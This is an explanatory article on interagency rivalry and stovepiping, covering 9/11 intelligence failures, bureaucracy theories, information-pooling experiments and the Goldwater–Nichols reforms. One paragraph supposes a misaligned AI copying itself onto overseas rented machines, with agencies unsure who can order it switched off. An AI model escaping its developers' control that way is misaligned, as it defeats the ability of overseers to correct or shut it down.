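# Interagency rivalry and stovepiping in responses to shared security threats

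## What interagency rivalry and stovepiping are

On January 5, 2000, an FBI agent posted to the CIA's Bin Laden unit drafted a message telling FBI headquarters that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda operative, held a valid US visa. A CIA desk officer added a note asking colleagues to hold the draft, and the CIA never sent it. Ten days after the agent drafted the message, Mihdhar was in Los Angeles, according to CBS News's account of the Justice Department's investigation. He later helped hijack an airliner on September 11, 2001.

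Interagency rivalry is competition between government bodies over turf, meaning the tasks, budget and authority that each regards as its own. Stovepiping happens when information goes up one organization's channel and misses people outside that channel who needed to see it. For decades, inquiries into security failures have tended to mention the two together. The WMD Commission examined US intelligence after the invasion of Iraq turned up no weapons of mass destruction. It listed six earlier reviews, the oldest from 1976, that had complained that the intelligence agencies coordinated poorly and resisted sharing. The complaint probably recurs both because the fault is very hard to cure and because the complaint is too vague to act on, though the vagueness is easier to fix.

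### Two senses of stovepiping

A stovepipe carries smoke from one stove straight up through the roof, with no opening into the next room and no filter. These two features have given the word two metaphorical meanings.

Older uses of "stovepiping" combine two meanings, failing to share information with other agencies and sending it straight to the top without vetting. In *to "stovepipe"*, a post to a mailing list on American English, Zimmer (2005) cites the newspaper columnist William Safire explaining the term in 1995. Safire called it spies' slang for "sending compartmentalized data directly up top", and complained that nobody else in the intelligence community vetted the data and nobody coordinated with law enforcement. By 2005 the two meanings were also being used separately. The exchange that Zimmer joined had begun with a television report about too little information getting out, in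 which a "culture of 'stovepiping'" caused important intelligence to be lost. Another member of the list replied with a dictionary's example sentence about too much getting through, in which political advisers stovepiped lies straight up to the White House.

The path of a report inside an agency shows where each fault occurs. *Two September 11 Hijackers*, a chapter of the Justice Department inspector general's report on the FBI before the attacks, describes this path at the CIA. An officer in the field collects information from a human source. This is raw intelligence, because analysts have not yet assessed the source or compared the information with other evidence. A reports officer then removes anything that would reveal the source or the method and publishes the rest in a message to many agencies or to a particular one. Analysts, who mostly work in a separate branch of the CIA, combine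 such reports with other material to produce finished intelligence, an assessment that they have checked, weighed and put into context.

Stovepiping can mean either that a report stays inside the agency that collected it or that a raw report reaches a president or minister before analysts have checked it.

The remedies pull in opposite directions. Blocked flow calls for wider distribution, shared databases and staff posted to one another's offices. Skipped checks call for patience: reports should wait for the analysts, and fewer people should be able to carry raw material to the top. Push hard on one remedy and the other fault tends to get worse. The 9/11 Commission's *How to Do It?*, the chapter of its 2004 report on reorganizing the US government, contains a good illustration. Officials who were anxious not to repeat the mistakes of 2001 had begun to circulate practically every reported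 threat, "however dubious", even to the president. In the other direction, every approval step is a place where a report can stall. The draft about Mihdhar needed a CIA manager's permission to go to the FBI, and the permission never came. (That step concerned release, and a release decision differs from an analyst's judgment of whether a report is true. The delay is the same to the agency that is waiting.)

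A government can pursue both aims by sharing reports with analysts in several agencies before anyone sends them up the chain of command. This takes time and skilled people, which are both scarce in a crisis.

### Four kinds of failure

Stovepiping covers only part of what goes wrong when several organizations face the same threat. There are four distinct failures: an agency withholds information, officials bypass a check, two organizations claim the same job, or no organization is responsible for it.

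Agencies sometimes withhold information deliberately, but none of the three patterns the 9/11 Commission described in the September 11 record requires ill will. In some cases, an agency could have obtained the information by asking, but nobody asked. In others, the information was distributed through a compartmented channel, one restricted to named people or programs. In the rest, an official asked for the information but could not get it. In the Commission's view, all three had in common a rule that people must demonstrate a "need to know" before they receive a secret, which assumes that somebody can tell in advance who will need it.

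When officials bypass a check, the fault often lies with the people who use intelligence, and the agencies may be the ones wronged. The political scientist James Pfiffner argues that high officials in the George W. Bush administration accepted intelligence on Iraq when it fitted their policy, and challenged, pressured and went around the agencies when it did not. But bypassing a check matters only if the check would have worked. The WMD Commission found many of the most basic processes for producing accurate intelligence "broken or underutilized". If that is right, errors would have got through even if every report had gone through the proper channel.

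Agencies that claim the same job lose time fighting over it. The CIA's inspector general found, according to CBS News, that the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, fought over their responsibilities in dealing with al-Qaeda well into 2001. Competing agencies also spread scarce staff across several units. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission counted four major units analyzing terrorism, two at the CIA, one in the Defense Department and one in the Department of Homeland Security, while the FBI was building up its own. There were not enough experienced experts to staff them all.

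But overlap can be useful because one agency may catch what another misses, a benefit that students of organizations call redundancy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, spends much of its effort looking for wasteful duplication, yet even its *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015) acknowledges that several agencies may properly work in one field when the task is large or complex. Overlap is therefore a failure only when the second agency adds delay without providing a useful check.

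A job can also belong to no agency. Such jobs tend to lie at a seam, a boundary between institutions where no one sees the whole threat, or no one clearly has the duty or power to act. The 9/11 Commission regularly asked its witnesses who the quarterback was. It concluded that in the missed opportunities it had studied, nobody was firmly in charge of the case, with the power to draw intelligence from anywhere in the government, assign tasks across agencies and track progress.

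A lead agency is the body formally assigned to direct or coordinate the response to a given kind of event. The same chapter describes the CIA as "plainly the lead agency confronting al Qaeda" before the attacks. But that role gave nobody command of a particular case once it crossed from abroad into the United States. The Commission described this problem with an older remark about Pearl Harbor, which blamed "responsibility so poorly defined or so ambiguously delegated that action gets lost".

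Agencies can dispute responsibility for some tasks while no agency takes charge of others. The inspector general's report that described the quarrel between the CIA and the NSA also found no coherent, functioning program for watchlisting, which means putting suspects' names on lists that other officials check.

### Rivalry, fragmentation and legal barriers

Knowing which of the four failures occurred does not explain why it occurred, and inquiries are often imprecise about the cause. The 9/11 Commission called "the human or systemic resistance to sharing information" the biggest impediment to good analysis, but human and systemic resistance are different diagnoses. Human resistance would change with the people or their incentives, while systemic resistance would persist even if the staff were replaced.

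Rivalry is a motive, so to show that it caused a failure, an investigator needs evidence of what people wanted, such as testimony, a candid memo, or a pattern of decisions that put the agency's interests ahead of the task. One agency's failure to tell another something is weak evidence of rivalry, because it can have many other causes.

GAO speaks of "fragmentation" when several federal agencies, or several parts of a single agency, work in the same broad area of national need and there is room to improve the service. Overlap means that agencies or programs have similar goals, activities or beneficiaries, and duplication means that they do the same thing for the same people. GAO cautions that these definitions do not indicate the root causes of the arrangement or whether its results are good or bad. A large number of programs is therefore weak evidence of a problem, and the number itself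 depends on how a program is defined. When GAO reviewed federal programs for science and mathematics education in 2012, it found 209 in 13 agencies. A year later, a White House committee using a different definition found 252 in 11 agencies.

An official who refuses to hand over a file because a statute forbids it is obeying the law, whatever the official may feel about the agency that asked. Before 2001 the best-known American legal barrier was "the wall", a set of restrictions that separated intelligence investigations from criminal ones. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2004) treats the wall separately from the everyday impediments between the CIA and the FBI. Those included how the agencies used detailees (staff on loan from one to the other), FBI employees' poor understanding of how the CIA reported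 information, weak procedures for recording what the FBI had received, and inadequate facilities in FBI field offices. Most of these were mundane but dangerous failures of office management rather than results of rivalry or law.

The existence of a law does not show that the law was the obstacle, because an agency can be more timid than the rules require. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General also found that the FBI had failed to make full use of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the statute that governs wiretaps and searches aimed at foreign agents.

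One rough test is to imagine that a single thing had been different and ask whether the failure would still have happened. If the information would have stayed put even among officials who wished each other success, rivalry was not the cause. The same question can be asked about a case in which one agency had held all the relevant tasks, or in which the legal restriction had not existed. The test gives a partial answer for the draft about Mihdhar. The message had to cross a boundary because foreign intelligence and domestic investigation belonged to separate agencies, and it could stop there because the CIA required approval. Whether rivalry played any part is unknown. *Two September 11 Hijackers* records that everyone the investigators interviewed about the draft said they remembered nothing about it.

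In practice the three causes reinforce one another. The 9/11 Commission observed that each department needs its own intelligence apparatus to carry out its legal duties, and that the result is a row of stoves "legally and politically entitled to have cast-iron pipes of their own". That entitlement gives an agency something to defend and a respectable reason to give when it refuses to share, which makes the real reason harder to establish.

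### The division of labor among security institutions

*Foreign intelligence* agencies collect secrets abroad. Congress created the CIA for this in 1947, and law and custom have kept it from taking a clear domestic role. The CIA has always shared this work with other agencies. The NSA and the agencies that run spy satellites and interpret their images belong to the Defense Department. In 2004, the 9/11 Commission counted 15 agencies or parts of agencies in the US intelligence community.

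*Domestic security services and police* deal with people at home, under laws that protect those people from the state. In the United States, the FBI both gathers intelligence and investigates crimes. In Britain, the Security Service (MI5) gathers intelligence, while the police make arrests. Domestic work inherently creates friction with foreign intelligence, because detectives want evidence that will stand up in open court and spies want to keep their sources secret.

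*Armed services* recruit, train and equip forces. In the American system, they then assign those forces to a joint commander, who directs soldiers, sailors and aircrews together. *Emergency management* agencies organize evacuation, shelter and supplies after a disaster. They depend on cooperation more than the other agencies do, because the trucks, troops and hospital beds they use usually belong to other organizations.

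The line between *national and local authority* runs across all of these. A mayor or governor commands the local police and knows the area. The national government has more money, the larger military force and most of the secret intelligence. In a federal country, each level also holds legal powers that the other cannot simply take over.

These divisions depend on being able to sort a threat by place and type, as foreign or domestic, crime or war, attack or accident. The 9/11 Commission, thinking chiefly of terrorist networks, warned in 2004 of challenges that "surpass the boundaries of traditional nation-states". Artificial intelligence makes the sorting harder still, because software can run in several countries at once. Suppose a misaligned AI, a system pursuing goals its developers and users did not intend, copied itself from an American company's data center onto rented machines overseas.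 The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, might know the most about what the model could do. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian networks and critical infrastructure, the FBI investigates computer crime, and the intelligence agencies watch foreign systems. The company would hold the most useful records, and foreign governments would have legal authority over the rented machines. Each of these bodies would have a sound claim to part of the problem, and someone would have to decide, probably within hours, which of them could order the machines switched off.

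## Why security agencies withhold information and compete

An official who withholds a report may be protecting the agency's position, or may not know that anyone else needs it. *Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015), a survey of organizational economics, makes much the same distinction between people who do not want to act in the organization's interest and people who lack the information to do so. The best-known theories of agency rivalry are about motives, but much of the experimental evidence on lost information concerns what people fail to notice, which is a reason for caution about treating rivalry as the first explanation.

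### Territory, budgets and autonomy

The economist Anthony Downs (1964) gave an early account of turf in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research organization with close ties to the US military. He assumed that officials pursue their own interests at least part of the time. He argued that every bureau tries to stake out, defend and expand a "territory" of policy. Because its work depends on what neighboring bureaus do, the boundaries are blurred and keep moving, and the bureau is always struggling with someone over them. Downs thought these fights could be quite rational, even if they look petty, because a bureau needs protection from its neighbors' uncoordinated decisions.

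Suppose two agencies are watching the same terrorist group, and one arrests a courier the other was following, ruining months of work. Each agency now has a reason to want control of the whole case, even if everyone involved is public-spirited. One type of public-spirited official in Downs's theory, the "advocate", judges proposals inside the organization fairly but takes its side against any outsider.

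Downs also noticed that bureaus can avoid fights by making their policies too narrow, or by ignoring one another when nobody presses them to coordinate. Two agencies that never quarrel may therefore cooperate no better than two that quarrel constantly.

William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the Defense Department, treated the head of a bureau in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) as someone who seeks the largest possible budget, since salary, staff, reputation and power all tend to grow with it. The legislature that funds the bureau knows less than the bureau does about what the work costs, and the bureau takes advantage of this. If the total budget is roughly fixed, another agency's success becomes a threat. Still, Niskanen wanted more competition between bureaus, because a legislature with two suppliers can compare them.

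The evidence for pure budget-seeking is mixed. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison 1968) describes an Air Force outburst over President Kennedy's first defense budget, which puzzled civilians in the Pentagon because the budget had raised the service's funds by about 4 percent. But it had also cut the Air Force's share of defense spending, and Allison thought the service cared a great deal about its share. In *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, the political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argues against pure budget-seeking on the grounds that much of an agency's budget passes straight through to contractors or other bodies and does little for the senior officials who would have to fight for it.

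James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies value autonomy more than money. An agency wants a task of its own, with few rivals doing the same work and few outsiders telling it how to do that work. It therefore resists anyone who moves into its core work and is wary of joint ventures. It may also refuse new tasks that do not fit, even when they come with funding. One of Wilson's examples was the FBI under J. Edgar Hoover, which for decades avoided narcotics enforcement. Wilson's account is the most useful of the three for explaining gaps in responsibility between agencies, because a job that belongs to no agency may be one that every agency has declined.

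### Routines, bargaining and the U-2 flights over Cuba

Self-interest may be the wrong starting point for explaining why agencies withhold information and compete. Allison, a political scientist, objected to explaining a government's actions as though one person had chosen them, and offered two other models. The organizational model treats these actions as the output of large organizations following standard procedures, so the best guide to what an agency will do tomorrow is what it is doing today. The bargaining model treats them as the result of bargaining among officials. Allison used the aphorism "where you stand depends on where you sit" to express how heavily officials' views depend on their jobs.

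Pearl Harbor illustrates how routine can do serious damage even if no one hoards information. According to Allison, the commander of the Pacific Fleet had received a war warning and news that Japan had ordered its embassies to destroy their code machines, yet the Navy did exactly the same things on December 7, 1941 as it had done on December 6.

Allison used the Cuban missile crisis as an example of a turf fight. On October 4, 1962, an interagency committee decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, where some analysts suspected that the Soviet Union was installing missiles. The flight that found them took place ten days later. Meanwhile, the State Department argued for safer options, including drones, while the CIA and the Air Force disputed whose pilots should fly. The Defense Department wanted a uniformed officer to fly the plane in case it came down. The CIA replied that this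 was intelligence work and that its U-2s were better at avoiding Soviet missiles. In the end, Air Force pilots learned to fly the CIA's planes. Allison considered the delay nearly inevitable, because "vigorous organizations are imperialistic" and many jobs do not fit neatly into one jurisdiction.

Records declassified later suggest that turf disputes played the smaller part in the delay. Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, traces the delay to September 10, when McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, pushed the CIA into flights that mostly avoided Cuban airspace. They feared an international incident, and Bundy asked whether anyone planning the missions "might want to provoke an incident". The CIA's rule against flying in cloudy weather then delayed the flights. Recognizable missile equipment reached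 the San Cristóbal area on September 17 or 18, but Washington did not establish that it was there until October 15.

The dispute over pilots can explain at most the last ten days of a five-week gap, and the State Department's objections caused some of that delay. Senior officials' caution and the distrust left by the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba did more harm. A dispute between two agencies is more interesting to read about than a schedule of cautious flights, and investigators who look no further will overstate its importance.

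### Agencies built by compromise

Some agencies are poorly equipped to coordinate from the day they open. The political scientist Amy Zegart argued in *Flawed by Design* (1999) that the departments which stood to lose power had a large say in designing America's central national security bodies. The CIA is the clearest case. Her later book *Spying Blind* (2007) recounts how the existing intelligence arms of the FBI, the State Department and the military services stripped the CIA of any strong power to centralize intelligence before it opened.

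Zegart argues that such flaws last because almost nobody gains by fixing them. Officials grow attached to their routines. Specialists lose track of what colleagues in other units know, a problem Zegart calls "structural secrecy". Presidents have little time to reorganize a spy agency and win few votes by doing so. Any major change also needs a law, which gives opponents several chances to weaken it.

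Security agencies have a further reason to resist central control. Intelligence agencies depend on one another in a way that the Environmental Protection Agency and the Social Security Administration do not, so officials in each intelligence agency tend to see another's gain in authority as their own loss. It makes sense for each agency to resist, even though the result is bad for all of them. Zegart counted 340 recommendations for reforming US intelligence between 1991 and 2001, of which agencies and politicians successfully carried out 35. This count gives trivial and vital proposals the same weight, and some of the proposals may have been bad ideas.

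Political bargains only partly explain why intelligence work is so divided. According to *Collaboration*, a chapter from the US National Academies, agencies also process different forms of intelligence, serve different customers and need workforces with different skills. Because of these differences, an intelligence service would probably still contain stovepipes even if its designers had no turf to protect.

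### The price of sharing

The decision to share can be written as an inequality. Suppose an agency holds a report that would help another agency. Sharing it would bring the public a benefit B, and the agency that supplied it would receive a share s of the credit. There is also a probability r that sharing leads to a leak, which would cause a loss L, such as an exposed informant. The agency shares when

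sB > rL

If B is 100, s is 0.2 and rL is 30, the agency expects to gain 20 and lose 30 by sharing the report, so it keeps it, even if everyone in the agency wishes the other agency well. The public would gain 100 against the same expected loss of 30, so sharing would leave the public 70 better off and the agency 10 worse off.

Rivalry adds to what an agency loses by sharing. If s rises to 0.4, the agency gains 40 from sharing, more than the 30 it stands to lose, so it shares the report. But if the other agency's success would also damage the first agency's standing by 15, the gain falls to 25, and the first agency withholds the report. Rivalry is the cause in this case, because without it the agency would share.

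The two cases call for different remedies. In the first, the two agencies already get along, so telling them to do so would achieve nothing. Reformers could instead give the supplier more than 30 percent of the credit, bring the expected loss from a leak below 20, or penalize withholding, provided that the expected penalty is more than 10. The actual risk of a leak, and how it grows with the number of readers, is a separate problem.

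Garicano and Posner (2005), in *Intelligence failures*, used organizational economics to examine the September 11 attacks and the mistaken belief that Iraq had kept banned weapons. They were concerned that the FBI combined police work with intelligence. A supervisor can count arrests but can hardly count the attacks that a tip to another agency helped prevent, so an ambitious agent will concentrate on arrests. They were also concerned about herding, in which analysts follow one another's conclusions and neglect their own evidence. Sharing information can encourage herding, so more sharing in response to the failures of 2001 could worsen the kind of error made over Iraq.

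### What pooling is worth

An agency can easily underestimate B, because a clue may be worth very little until someone combines it with others. Suppose 1 in 100 people who come to official notice is planning an attack. Three agencies each hold a different clue about the same man, and each clue is five times as likely to turn up if he is a plotter as if he is not. This factor of five is called the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, multiplies the odds that he is a plotter by it.

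The odds that the man is a plotter start at 1 to 99. Each agency alone sees only one clue, which raises the odds to 5 to 99, a probability of about 5 percent. All three clues together raise them to 125 to 99, or about 56 percent. Without any agency collecting new information, he has gone from one weak lead among many to someone who is more likely than not a plotter.

Sharing among only some agencies may not be enough to trigger a full investigation. Two clues give odds of 25 to 99, or a probability of about 20 percent. If investigators open a full case only at 25 percent, they won't open one until the third agency shares its clue, even if the first two cooperate perfectly.

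The calculation assumes that the clues are independent. If all three agencies relied on the same informant, they have only one clue, and the correct probability is still 5 percent. An analyst who counts that clue three times will arrive at 56 percent and raise a false alarm. The analyst therefore needs to know the source of each report, which is often what the collecting agency most wants to hide.

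### Failing to pool without a rival in sight

Groups lose information even when nobody has a reason to hoard it. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", tasks in which a group can identify the best choice only by combining facts that each member holds alone. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student body president. When every student had read all the information, 83 percent of the groups chose the candidate with the most good points.

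For other groups, Stasser and Titus divided up the best candidate's good points, so that each student saw only a few but the group together had them all. Fewer than a quarter of these groups made the right choice. The students tended to dwell on what everyone already knew and on facts that supported their initial preferences.

The result has held up well. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all the information. They also mentioned far more of the facts they held in common than of the facts only one member knew, by two standard deviations.

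Expertise does not remove the problem. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998), in *Diagnosing groups*, gave teams of three physicians two hypothetical cases to diagnose. The physicians brought up shared information earlier and more often than information only one of them had. Discussing shared information may contribute very little to a decision. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, and the quality of the decision depended only on how much unshared information came up.

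It is unclear how far these findings apply to intelligence officers and detectives, because researchers design the tasks so that the shared facts point to the wrong answer, and nobody knows how often real cases do that. *Motivated information processing in group decision making* (Toma and Vasiljevic, 2012) also questions the usual assumption that members of such groups are cooperating. People can want to win an argument even when only an imaginary student election is at stake. The students were in one room, with no secrets to keep or budgets to defend. Agencies with separate buildings and computer systems would probably do worse, even if everyone acted in good faith.

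Changing how people see the task may help. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (Stasser and Stewart, 1992), students discussed a murder mystery. Groups that believed they had enough evidence to solve it made better use of clues that only one member held than groups that believed they could only make a judgment.

### Overlap as insurance

Martin Landau made the classic argument for overlapping agencies in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), borrowing from engineers who build reliable machines out of unreliable parts. If two agencies each miss 20 percent of plots and their failures are independent, only 4 percent of plots will escape both. Even if their failures are somewhat correlated, a second agency helps as long as it sometimes succeeds where the first fails. Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems* (1985) formalized the argument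 and applied it to public transit in American cities.

Downs defended duplication for a different reason. He argued that officials distort what they tell their superiors and that the distortion tends to accumulate as a report moves up the hierarchy, so leaders need redundant channels and ways to bypass the middle layers to find out how much they are missing. This argument gives a president a legitimate reason to read raw intelligence.

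Besides adding salaries, overlap between agencies can increase false alarms. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, observes that fallible people accept bad ideas as well as reject good ones. If either agency can raise the alarm, and each wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless people, together they will flag 19 percent, again assuming that their mistakes are independent.

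In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) argued that adding guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure. A single fault may defeat every layer of protection at once, and each new guard might be a thief. Guards may slack off because they expect someone else to catch the intruder, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

Slacking is less alarming than it first appears, because it cancels the benefit of a second agency only if each agency's failure rate more than doubles. If each of the two agencies relaxes until it misses 45 percent of plots, together they miss about 20 percent, which is what one diligent agency would have missed alone. The government is then paying for a second agency without reducing the number of missed plots.

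Common failures look like the more serious worry. If each agency still misses only 20 percent of threats, but half of those misses have a cause that affects both agencies, such as a forged document that both believe, the pair misses about 11 percent. That is nearly three times the 4 percent expected if their misses were independent. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common failures.

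Whether agencies slack off also depends on their goals. Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) models a leader who chooses how many agencies to assign to a task. Assigning several helps when the agencies do not share the leader's goals. If even one of them largely does, the others can leave the work to it, and several agencies can do worse than one. A president who trusts one agency to care about a threat may therefore do better to give the job to that agency alone.

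### Which of these theories could be wrong

Some of these theories are very hard to refute. Downs allows that officials may want power, security, convenience or the public good, so almost anything they do fits one of these motives. Allison's bargaining model has a similar weakness, because it explains people's views by their personalities and past commitments as well as their jobs. When Rusk and Bundy argued for caution over Cuba, Robert Kennedy reportedly wanted to continue the flights "and the hell with the international issues". Nobody could have predicted this from his job as attorney general. Downs's claim that any attempt to control one complex organization tends to generate another is easier to check, because researchers can count the coordinating offices that remain after a reform.

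Niskanen's theory would be doubtful if agencies regularly refused well-funded work, and Wilson's would be doubtful if they regularly accepted work that did not suit them. Allison's organizational model does not easily explain crises in which agencies quickly improvise a new way of working together. The sharing inequality implies that the same officials will share more once they receive more credit or face less risk. If they do not, incentives were probably not the main obstacle. If the hidden-profile experiments are a good guide, friendly colleagues in the same office should also fail to share some information.

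Zegart makes the riskiest prediction, that attempts to change how agencies work almost always fail or emerge much weakened, and that bigger changes meet stronger resistance. Zegart argues that even a catastrophe does little to alter this, and judged in 2007, nearly six years after the September 11 attacks, that the worst deficiencies in US intelligence remained. A sweeping reform that became law over agencies' opposition and changed how they worked would be strong evidence against this view. The obvious candidate is the law that Congress passed in 1986 to make the armed services fight together.

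## Interservice rivalry and the Goldwater–Nichols Act

The Goldwater–Nichols Act of 1986 changed who commands American forces in war and what an officer must do to become a general or admiral. Its purpose was jointness, in which several armed services plan, train and fight under one commander. During the Second World War, the War Department and the Navy Department were still separate and answered only to the president. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Campaign for Goldwater-Nichols*, the individual services remained the real centers of power in the Defense Department until the 1980s.

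Reformers based much of their case on two operations, a failed rescue in Iran and a poorly executed victory in Grenada. Both had serious problems that a better joint system could have prevented, but the evidence that interservice rivalry caused these problems is weaker than the usual account suggests.

### The Iran hostage rescue

On the evening of April 24, 1980, eight helicopters left the aircraft carrier Nimitz for a landing site in the Iranian desert called Desert One, nearly 600 nautical miles away. They were to refuel there from C-130 transport planes and collect the troops who would free the American hostages in Tehran. The plan required six working helicopters at Desert One. One crew abandoned its aircraft after a warning of rotor failure, another turned back in a dust cloud when its instruments failed, and a third arrived with a broken hydraulic pump. That left five, so the commander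 called off the mission. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit a C-130 and eight men died.

Six senior officers under Admiral James Holloway reviewed the failed rescue mission. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), usually called the Holloway report, attributes the abort directly to helicopter failures and poor visibility, but it also describes an improvised organization. The planners had set aside an existing plan for counterterrorist operations and built a task force from scratch. Authority was clear from the president down to the task force commander and vague below that. The senior Marine officer believed he was in charge of the helicopters. The commander may have thought otherwise, since he directed much of the helicopter training through an Air Force general whom others took for a consultant on Iran. The whole force never rehearsed together, and at Desert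 One some helicopter pilots did not recognize the authority of the people giving them orders.

Both kinds of stovepiping occurred. The task force's weather team had a table showing how often dust hung in the air over that part of Iran, but to preserve secrecy the team had no direct contact with the pilots, who flew into the dust without warning. The pilot who turned back was about 25 minutes from clear air, and he said afterwards that he would probably have continued if he had known. The crew of the leading C-130 did know, but the task force's strict limits on radio traffic kept the news from reaching him. With his helicopter, the mission could have continued past Desert One. Someone had also given helicopter crews an unevaluated report about Iranian radar that contradicted the analysts' final conclusions, and it may have affected how high some of them flew.

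Secrecy explains most of this better than rivalry does. A weather officer and a pilot from the same service would have been just as far apart under those rules. Secrecy also held down the number of helicopters. The reviewers thought that a planner free of such constraints would have asked for at least ten, and that the Nimitz could have launched eleven. Suppose each helicopter had a one-in-four chance of dropping out, independently of the others. Eight would then leave the necessary six about 68 percent of the time, and eleven would do so about 97 percent of the time. (Dust can stop several helicopters at once, so the real gain would have been smaller.)

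Navy and Marine pilots flew minesweeping helicopters on the commando raid, although the Air Force had 96 pilots of similar helicopters who were current in long-range flight and aerial refueling. A popular explanation for the raid's failure is that every service demanded a share of the mission, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewers attributed the choice of pilots to the choice of helicopter. The minesweeper had the best mix of range, payload and fit with a carrier, so the planners took a squadron that already flew it and added Marines who knew assault missions. The reviewers thought Air Force pilots would probably have learned the job faster, but they judged the issue "not crucial" and doubted that any other crews would have done better that night.

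Interservice rivalry may have done its damage earlier. *Memorandum From William Odom of the National Security Council Staff* gave the White House a much angrier reading of the full classified report. Odom blamed the rivalry for preventing an effective standing task force, which the rescuers lacked, from emerging in 1977. He also noted that nobody had named a commander for the Navy's part of the force, and called this the Navy's standard way of avoiding truly joint organizations. Odom was an Army officer accusing the Navy, and he only suspected the bad relations he described. But he was writing in private, and he put some of the blame on himself.

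### Grenada

In October 1983 the United States invaded the Caribbean island of Grenada, where some 600 American medical students were living and a hard-line Marxist faction had killed the prime minister. Nearly 8,000 American troops took part, and 19 of them died. In *Operation Urgent Fury*, the Joint Chiefs' official history, Cole (1997) describes an operation that achieved all its objectives but had serious faults in its execution.

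The staff of a naval fleet, which had little or no experience of large ground operations, was in charge. An early version of the plan would have put a Navy captain temporarily in command of an Army major general. The Joint Chiefs changed that, and two days before the landings they sent another Army general, Norman Schwarzkopf, to advise the admiral. Navy radios could not communicate with the Army's secure sets, so soldiers within sight of warships had to wait for Air Force gunships and Army helicopters to come from farther away. On the third day, a team directing naval air strikes without the Army's codes and frequencies failed to coordinate an attack on a sniper. Navy jets hit an Army brigade headquarters and wounded 17 soldiers.

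The most famous story about Grenada is less reliable. A soldier who cannot reach another service by radio telephones Fort Bragg, North Carolina, to ask for fire support. We Are The Mighty's *That time a soldier used a payphone to call in artillery support* collects several versions, including one in which paratroopers use a calling card and one in which a trooper calls his wife. According to the Navy SEAL Museum, the callers were Navy commandos in the governor's mansion who had left their satellite equipment on a helicopter and whose only working radio had run out of power. If that version is right, the call is not evidence of incompatible equipment, because even a compatible radio would not have worked without power.

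Haste and secrecy account for much of what went wrong. General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that the planning had taken about 48 hours. To prevent leaks, the planners had left out experts in logistics and other fields. Atlantic Command, which ran the operation, had a headquarters in Key West with officers from all the services, but the admiral in charge chose the fleet staff near him in Norfolk to save time and protect the secret. The radio problems look like the result of services buying equipment separately for years, a form of fragmentation that would have hampered even units that got on very well. Cole quotes a Joint Staff review that singled out for praise the officers who had already served a tour on a joint staff.

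### Four years and 241 days

The campaign for reform had begun in February 1982, when General David Jones, Vessey's predecessor as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress that the system he headed did not work. The Joint Chiefs advised the president as a committee, and every member except the chairman also ran a service. A chief who compromised for the common good had to explain it to his own staff, so the committee tended to settle on advice that none of them opposed. Officers on the Joint Staff, which served the committee, depended on their own services for promotion.

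Locher (2001), in *Has It Worked?*, counted four years and 241 days of "bitter battle" between Congress and the services, longer than American involvement in the Second World War. James Locher led the main study behind the law as a Senate staff member and later told the story in his book *Victory on the Potomac*. He writes as one of the winners, but nobody seems to dispute that the services resisted, the Navy and Marine Corps hardest of all. According to Turcotte (2003), a review of the book also titled *Victory on the Potomac*, Barry Goldwater and Sam Nunn, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, were driven by the belief that the system was broken and gave civilian leaders poor military advice.

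Locher's study, published in October 1985 as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Defense Organization* (1985), called for replacing the Joint Chiefs. A Pentagon spokesman replied that there was no need for "drastic, fundamental changes", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985). Congress dropped the proposal to replace the Chiefs, which may have helped the other reforms by making them look moderate. In February 1986, a commission appointed by President Reagan and led by David Packard, a businessman and former deputy defense secretary, also recommended a stronger chairman. Because the president had appointed the commission, the Pentagon could not easily dismiss its recommendation as congressional meddling. The Senate passed its bill 95 to 0 in May, and Reagan signed the final Act on October 1.

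The Goldwater–Nichols Act counts against Zegart's pessimism about big reforms, because it was large and most of it survived the Pentagon's opposition. But it took an unusual combination of a dissenting chairman, recent embarrassments in the field and two senators willing to spend years on the fight. It was also the first success on this scale in nearly four decades, so her theory still holds as a claim that such reforms are unlikely.

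### How the Act works

The Act made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the principal military adviser to the president, the defense secretary and the National Security Council, and put the Joint Staff under his direction. The chiefs had previously given advice as a body. The chairman now gives his own advice and must pass on the other chiefs' disagreements, but they can no longer dilute his advice by withholding consent.

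The Act also set the chain of command to run from the president to the defense secretary and then directly to the combatant commanders, who direct all American forces in a region or for a special function. The chairman can pass on orders but commands no troops, and the service chiefs only supply the forces. Rumbaugh (2014) notes in *The Best Man for the Job?* that the combatant commands no longer belong to a single service. In a May 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut of at least 20 percent in active-duty four-star posts, and a further cut in generals and admirals alongside a redrawing of the joint commands. Such cuts do not change whom the commanders answer to.

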